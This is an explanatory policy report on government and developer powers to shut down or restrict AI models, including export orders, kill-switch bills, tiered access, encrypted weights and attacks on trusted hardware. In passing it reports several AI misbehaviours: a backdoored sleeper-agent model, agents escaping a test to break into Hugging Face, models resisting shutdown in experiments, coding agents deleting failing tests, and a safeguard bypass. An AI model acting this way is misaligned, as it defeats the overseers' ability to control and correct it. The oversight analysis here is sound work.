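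Anthropic says the classifier it added before Fable 5 returned blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That is a strong result against one known technique, but it does not show how well the classifier would block new ones. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Days after the model's return, some users complained that it now censored basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic reported that the US Commerce Department's AI testing center had examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

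Anthropic switched the whole model off within hours of the order, but it took 18 days to block one behavior to the government's satisfaction and get the controls lifted. Negotiation accounted for some of that time, but a new classifier also requires rules, training examples and tests that a shutdown doesn't.

Anthropic drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to help settle such disputes faster. It scores a bypass from 0 to 4 on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A bypass that gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores zero, whatever its other ratings. A bypass that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have scored high in December 2021, when the draft assumes no other tool could find it. It would score zero today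 because every scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably also score at or near zero. The scale would be more convincing if outsiders did the scoring, since the developers decide which existing tools to compare a bypass against.

### Narrowing the classifiers

Anthropic spent the following months reducing wrongful blocks. In August it rewrote the biology rules to allow everyday health and educational questions, and switches to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in its testing. Fable 5 continued to pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. With Fable 5.1 in September, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Fable 5.2 in November cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent, according to Help Net Security's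 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Multiplied together, these figures put cybersecurity blocks at about a sixth of their summer level and biology blocks at about a tenth, though Anthropic did not measure every step in the same way.

Fewer blocks do not necessarily mean a more accurate classifier. Some of the September reduction came from a rule change that let Fable users search for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Anthropic says the November safeguards are as robust as the ones they replaced, and it had commissioned two outside organizations to test the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests among AI models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according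 to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and they mostly count how often the classifiers fire. Its posts on Fable 5's safeguards don't include the computing power the classifiers use or an estimate of how many harmful requests get through in real use. That estimate would be hard to produce, since a developer learns of a missed request only if someone reports it or a later review finds it.

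### Fable for everyone, Mythos for verified users

A developer can find out who a customer is before giving access, while a classifier works only from the conversation. Anthropic built its two tiers, Fable and Mythos, on this idea and can lift the safeguards for Mythos customers one field at a time. At launch, cybersecurity partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned to let selected biologists use it without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. By November, organizations could apply through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program.

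Tiered access helps most with dual-use work, where the provider cannot tell from the request whether the purpose is legitimate. Krikorian reports that Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in a single release of Firefox after Mythos Preview found them. Blocking everyone from using the model to find vulnerabilities would have prevented that work along with the attacks.

Verification is slow, though, and it excludes people who pose no danger. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations while it discussed wider access with the government. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone may have trouble qualifying. Business customers outside the verification program can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code for vulnerabilities and checks whether someone has fixed them. This gives them the model's ability to find flaws without general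 access to it. The restriction is a little like Waymo's because it limits where customers can use the model.

Verified customers can also misuse the model, so Anthropic still needs to monitor them. The 30-day retention rule was unpopular with companies that handle confidential data. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Anthropic could still detect misuse through automated checks, but a dishonest customer would be reviewing its own conduct.

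Both tiers use the same weights, so only the settings on Anthropic's servers keep a Fable customer from using the unrestricted model. A wrong setting or a stolen Mythos login would give an outsider the capabilities that the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic could close the account as soon as it noticed.

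## Government power to order a shutdown

Anthropic chose the terms of its Fable and Mythos tiers and can change them at any time, but the June 2026 suspension began with an order from the US Commerce Department. The quality of such an order depends on the rules about who may give it, what they must know first and how they can correct a mistake. Congress has passed no law that settles these points for AI, so the department used export controls, which exist mainly to regulate goods and technical information leaving the country.

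### The legal basis of the June order

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine when a company needs a license to send goods, software or technical information abroad. The bureau usually changes these rules publicly, but it can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter that imposes a license requirement immediately. Commerce has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

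The letter to Anthropic required a license before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation fits poorly with an order that also covered Canadians and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

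This process did not require Commerce to publish its evidence, hold a hearing or set an end date. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to make a more basic claim, such as that Commerce exceeded its authority. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, partly on that ground. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on the main question.

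### Whether remote use is an export

Rozenshtein asks what, if anything, Anthropic sends abroad when a person in another country types a prompt, and considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest part of the model to treat as controlled technology. But they stay on the servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may be the people who would fix the flaw that worried the government.

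A model's answers are harder to classify. The export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. If it does, Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would depend on whether Anthropic's filters could block such answers, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the models, not their answers, and did not specify which controlled items the answers would help anyone develop.

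Commerce's past guidance weakens the case for treating access as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of hosted software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, quotes the 2014 opinion in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*: "there is no export of software in the cloud-based storefront". The regulations do treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but the Harvard Law Review essay argues that a Fable user receives only an answer, not the weights or code.

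Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect enough of a model's answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation. The essay compares these answers to object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, yet the regulations do not count giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The comparison helps Anthropic but is imperfect, because distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing source code. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories practice distillation.

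In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licenses for remote access to controlled technology. By late November, the bill had still passed only the House (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power. Based on the text of the rules, the critics of the June order have the stronger case.

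The order's defenders rely more on urgency. According to Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, they argue that if officials believe a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, they should stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is reasonable in an emergency, as long as someone does settle the merits later. After June, Commerce and Anthropic negotiated a solution in private, and the legal question remained unresolved.

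Commerce also never published the standard it applied. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two possible tests. Under an incremental-risk test, the government restricts a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not. Anthropic's defense in June followed this logic, as does its severity scale for bypasses. Under a capability test, the government can restrict a model for having a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too.

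The capability test would cover nearly every leading model, but it is easier to apply than the incremental test, which requires detailed, current knowledge of models worldwide. Another argument for the capability test is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. A Commerce Department center already tests leading models before release, but Hoefer says the government still has no published rule linking test results to restrictions, and warns that one-off orders could add up to a rule that nobody deliberately adopted.

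### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write binding rules. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

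The department would also have to consider requiring graduated restrictions, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The final rules could still omit these measures. Within 180 days, the department would publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown.

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others through a hosted service or a similar interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department could revise both definitions every year.

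The government could order a restriction only after one of these incidents:

- The system causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend.
- Someone sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
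- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

The last item is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and many models have done something similar. Much would depend on the judgment of the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order.

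Under the bill, the secretary could order action proportionate to the incident, up to a complete shutdown. The company's staff would carry out the order, and the government would have no shutdown switch of its own. The company would then have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit, technical data or an on-site inspection. The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself.

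A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can take its case to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum emergency fine would cost it roughly two weeks' revenue for each day it defied an order. The largest developers earn many times as much, so the fine would deter them less.

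### Incidents the bill would miss

Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June suspension and the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill's text does not clearly cover either one.

In June, researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had reported deaths or major damage, and the model had not changed the safeguards on its own. Under the bill, officials would have had no power to act on a warning unless they could show that one of the listed incidents had taken place. The revenue test could also have been an obstacle if it applies to each model separately, because a model released three days earlier had earned nothing in the previous year.

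Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Lieu's bill might not cover such an attack, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing".

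There is a good reason for some such exclusion. Developers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown to study the behavior, and they would have a reason to test less if every provoked response counted as an incident. A narrower exclusion could protect these experiments while still counting cases where a model reaches systems outside the test as incidents.

The hosted-service condition excludes companies that only publish weights for download. The department would have to consider how developers release weights when it revises the definitions, so it might include these companies later. They still could not shut down copies that others had already downloaded.

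### Acting before an incident

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a rival bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the government act earlier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The power also covers development and internal use, so it could reach an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face attack.

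The evidence could come from outside the government. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors, and an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary.

The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would last at most 45 days. A company that asked for a hearing within ten days would get a decision within 30 days of asking, and the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken order could keep a model offline for weeks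 before a judge reviewed it.

The FRONTIER Act also deals with copies outside the developer's direct control. An order would bind anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer, probably including a cloud company that runs the model for it, and would cover modified versions and later models trained substantially on the restricted model's output. Enforcing the order against foreign laboratories would be harder.

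On November 26 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants a vote before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, when both bills will lapse if they are unfinished. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports a mandatory kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

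Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). AP reported on December 4 that Congress had no consensus on what a final law should contain (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers in January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In September he dismissed AI leaders' calls for regulation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

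The government can also restrict a release without issuing an order. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 another AI developer announced it was limiting its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Such a request requires no formal finding and cannot be appealed, and a company that has just seen a competitor lose two models has good reason to agree.

### Europe, California and Britain

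Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mostly concerned delays to the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and did not change Article 93.

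A provider that fails to comply with the European Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can examine the model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to risks. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a dialogue in which the provider offers binding commitments. Unless the matter is urgent, the provider has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

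This procedure gives a company more protection than the June letter did, but it is poorly suited to stopping an agent during an attack. It also applies only to the European market. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks and kept serving users elsewhere.

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability two years before Lieu's bill. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down in place before they began training it. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, which excluded downloaded weights that the developer could not shut down. Operators of large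 computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off customers who were training such models. The state attorney general could have asked a court to intervene, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*). He argued that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to maintain a shutdown capability.

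British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI in a speech on November 30, 2026, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal so far consists of principles, but governments could decide that human oversight includes the power to order a shutdown. An agreement that included this power would matter most for a model whose developer is in another country, where a British order has little force.

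### Who should hold the power

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act worry that officials will use it against companies they dislike. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says a mandated switch over an information system is "extraordinarily dangerous" if someone abuses it. He also sees a threat to free speech. Similar concerns helped end a 2010 proposal for emergency government control of the internet.

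A federal judge found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this proves that Commerce acted out of hostility, since the bypass was real. But outsiders had no way to tell whether it did, because the letter was secret and there was no published standard.

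Supporters can answer that the government already has this power in a less accountable form, and that a statute would add findings, records and appeals. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write such a statute. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models on the basis of outside assessments, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

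A new shutdown procedure constrains officials only if it replaces the old one. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave export controls as they are, so an administration could still restrict a model by sending an export-control letter. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to avoid that procedure by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

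Another objection is that the law would reassure people without protecting them. Thierer expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop there, "as opposed to competing on safety". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, replies that no current law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. A legal minimum would help, but only if the switch works. The bill provides for an audit after an emergency order but does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. The department could require regular drills in its rules, and these would test the switch better than a company's written assurance.

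A mandatory switch might also attract attackers. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares it to a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a built-in way to read messages. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the flaw that the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users keep the chip's encryption while evading the government's access, but did not let strangers read their messages. The AI bill also doesn't give the government its own access to models. Developers of hosted models can already stop them, and an attacker who takes over those controls can do damage with or without the law.

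Shutdown orders create a new risk because someone could forge one. A company needs a way to verify that an emergency order comes from the secretary, and the bill does not specify one. Calling a known official back would catch a crude forgery, but it would take some minutes. The danger would be much greater if governments had their own switches, as the advocacy group ControlAI proposes in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*. ControlAI argues that a regulator may need to stop several companies' models at once and currently has no infrastructure for doing so. Such a system would save time in an emergency, but someone with one stolen government login could then shut down several companies' models.

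A shutdown order, even a correct one, would harm everyone who relies on the model. The CyberScoop article warns about the effect on banks, power grids and water systems that run on AI agents, and says foreign governments may avoid American models if Washington can order them offline. The events of June lent some support to that second concern. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, argues instead that customers will trust systems with reliable brakes: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". Both could be right about different customers, or even about the same one. A hospital might want a developer to be able to stop a malfunctioning agent and still fear that a foreign official could stop the whole service.

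The AI Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. Its emergency provisions would require only that an order be proportionate and that the company notify users as far as practicable. Congress could also require officials to consider a fallback, such as the older Claude model that Notion used in June, before ordering a complete shutdown.

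## Models running on machines the developer does not control

A developer can carry out an order to shut down a model only if it can access the model. For much of 2026, Anthropic told two courts that it could not access Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through platforms that other companies run. Some of these platforms are inside classified military networks.

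### The alleged kill switch

The dispute started over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems.

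The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The Pentagon added in a court filing, quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, that the company might do this if it felt the military was crossing its "red lines".

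Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026) sets out Anthropic's evidence that its role in a deployment ends once it delivers a model to the Pentagon or its contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To update the model, Anthropic has to deliver a new one, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before anyone can use it in operations. The two disputed limits were only written terms, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

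Most of this came from a declaration by an Anthropic executive, but the government offered nothing to rebut it and relied on part of the same declaration. The government also changed its argument. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to shut off or alter Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his next declaration covered only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The concern was now a poisoned update, meaning a new model with hidden harmful behavior.

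The second argument is harder to dismiss. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, showed that a model could be trained to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, and tests that never included the trigger would miss it. But every AI supplier could plant hidden behavior like this, and Lin noted that many ordinary software vendors could too. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted.

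### Two courts disagree

Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also found that the statute, which concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, did not cover an open disagreement about contract terms.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep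 it from doing authorized work (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas had raised this point at the hearing in May, Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. He said the technology changes so fast that it hardly mattered whether the judges considered the current model or the one the military would need three months later. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

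The appeals court's decision depended on the real influence a developer has over a model before delivery, not on a kill switch. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to resolve the problem. The appeals court counted refusals against the company. Refusals that come from training remain in the model wherever it runs, including on a sealed network, and the developer cannot remove them remotely.

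On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court to refuse on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Lin's injunction protects Anthropic from the broader federal ban, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts.

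Only the Pentagon could shut off the Claude models it was using, and it took about eight months to do so. Hegseth had allowed six months, until the end of August. In October, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain*). Until the week before, it was still using Claude to analyze intelligence and in operations against Iran, according to people who spoke to the BBC (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, published by Prensa Libre). Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University said such systems can be complicated to remove. The BBC could not establish the reason for the delay, and the department may simply have wanted to keep a useful tool for longer.

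### Encrypted weights and keys that expire

A developer could build the hold on an installed model that Anthropic says it lacks. The method combines encryption with remote attestation, the signed evidence from a chip about what it is running:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the customer only the encrypted file. The decryption key stays on a key server that the developer controls.
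2. The customer's machine starts the developer's approved software inside a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor, which sends the key server a signed report on that software.
3. If the report is genuine and the software is the approved version, the key server sends the key in a form that only that protected environment can read.
4. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer requests. When its permission runs out, it erases the key and the weights, and the machine has to go through the check again.

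Enforcement here depends on the approved software. To shut the model down, the developer declines to renew the keys. To remove one capability, it can approve only a new version of the software with a stricter classifier and refuse keys to machines that still run the old one. Unlike the owner of an ordinary copy, the customer therefore cannot choose to skip an update.

The decryption key does not expire, so anyone who copies it out of the protected environment can decrypt the file forever. The time limit therefore works only as long as the software enforces it. The software also needs a measure of time that the customer cannot falsify, since the owner of a machine can set back its clock or freeze a program. Counting the text the model has generated is safer than relying on a clock, because a frozen model generates no text.

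Companies already sell parts of this system. Nvidia's recent data-center chips can keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, a feature called confidential computing. Google announced in 2025 that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centers on Nvidia chips with this protection.

On a sealed network, the machine cannot contact the developer's key server. If the customer runs the server, the developer can no longer disable the model by refusing to renew its key. If the developer runs it, someone has to carry each renewal in by hand, and a military customer would be accepting exactly the power that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having. The appeals court's ruling makes this arrangement even harder to sell. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for unpaid bills would now be a supply chain risk.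 A developer that can let a model's key expire is in much the same position. A bank or a hospital might accept the arrangement if each renewal lasted for weeks and the contract limited the reasons for refusing one.

### Physical attacks on protected processors

The arrangement depends on the second step, in which a processor sends the key server accurate information about itself. In the fall of 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection with inexpensive equipment and physical access to the machine.

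*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald et al.) used a device that cost about $50 to break the protections of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with an older type of memory. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran et al.) used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract the secret key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestation reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) extended this result to newer server memory for a similar price. It extracted signing keys from Intel's current technology, attacked AMD's, and showed that someone with such a key could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips.

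The loss of a signing key is the worst of these results for a developer. A customer with a forged report could have the decryption key sent to an unprotected machine, and would then have a permanent, unencrypted copy of the model. Chipmakers can revoke a stolen signing key once they learn of the theft, but that does not recover weights already decrypted.

Intel and AMD answered that these products are not meant to prevent attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. That limit suits their main market, companies that rent servers in guarded data centers. These customers worry about other software on the machine and about prying administrators, but have little reason to fear that the cloud provider will take the hardware apart. The vendors do fix flaws that can be exploited without physical access. In January 2026, for example, researchers at Germany's CISPA center published StackWarp,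 an attack on AMD's protected machines that requires only control of the host's software, and AMD supplied a patch. But a developer that wants to keep control of a model in a customer's building may face an adversary who owns the building and has physical access to the hardware.

The attacks took expertise and time alone with the machine. A bank that copied a developer's model would risk a lawsuit to get something it can already use under its contract. Encrypted weights and expiring keys may therefore work quite well with ordinary commercial customers, particularly if the contract allows inspections. They would not stop a state, or a criminal group that bought a server through a front company.

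### The secure weight module

Some security specialists want hardware that its owner cannot open without destroying the contents. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible projects, drawing on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Confidential computing came fourth in importance. A tamper-proof secure weight module, a specialized device to protect weights against theft or misuse, came eighth. The ranking is evidence that the people consulted consider the module important, but it does not show that anyone knows how to build one.

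Banks already use hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys, perform the calculations that need them and erase them if someone breaks in. A key is tiny and the module uses it briefly, but a model with a trillion weights occupies about a terabyte at one byte per weight, and the chips read those weights constantly as they generate text. A similar module for model weights would probably have to enclose the AI chips, their memory and a way to cool them, with only one narrow connection for requests and answers.

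The narrow connection would itself protect the weights by limiting how fast they could be copied. A module serving 1,000 users at 100 tokens a second each, with about four bytes of text per token, would send out 400 kilobytes a second. Even if an attacker controlled all of this output and used it only to smuggle out weights, copying a terabyte would take about 29 days. A module could also enforce a shutdown by erasing the weights when a license lapsed or its sensors detected an intrusion. After a false alarm, the customer would have no model until the developer delivered a new copy. AI chip makers face the same tradeoff when they consider chip-level licenses.

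### Trying to recall an open-weight model

None of this applies once a developer has published unencrypted weights. In April 2024, a Microsoft team released WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, saying it had missed a required toxicity test. Users had already downloaded the files and some reposted them elsewhere, so even this quick withdrawal did not recall the model.

Delisting a model deters casual users, but it also removes the official page, with its warnings and documentation. People who still want the model are left with copies of uncertain origin that someone may have altered. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face, the main model-hosting site, had more than two million public models by 2025. Many were modified versions of other models, so a thorough delisting would have to find a model's modified versions as well as the original.

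Some licenses give the developer a legal claim against users who break the terms. Meta's license for its Llama models ends after such a breach, and the user must then delete the model. A large company would probably comply, while an anonymous user would not. Many other developers have given up this claim. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model under the MIT license, which allows nearly any use and gives DeepSeek no way to withdraw permission from people who keep the copyright notice.

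A developer can also stop publishing new versions and fixes. This eventually matters to a business that wants a current, supported product, but someone using an old model for fraud does not need updates.

Pressure on hosting companies probably has the most effect, because the strongest open models need expensive machines. A trillion-weight model compressed to half a byte per weight, a common format, takes up 500 gigabytes. Holding it takes at least four Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the memory for the conversation itself. Many users therefore rent chips or pay a company to run the model for them, and a government can order those companies to stop. This pressure does not work on smaller models. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see them.

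Gomes also argues that such restrictions may backfire if governments offer no supervised alternative, by pushing users toward foreign providers and hidden machines. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions on chips and workplace chatbots, but they are indirect evidence for his argument because they do not show how many users of a delisted model would seek out another copy. Those who did would likely include the users a government most wants to stop.

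### Locks trained into the weights

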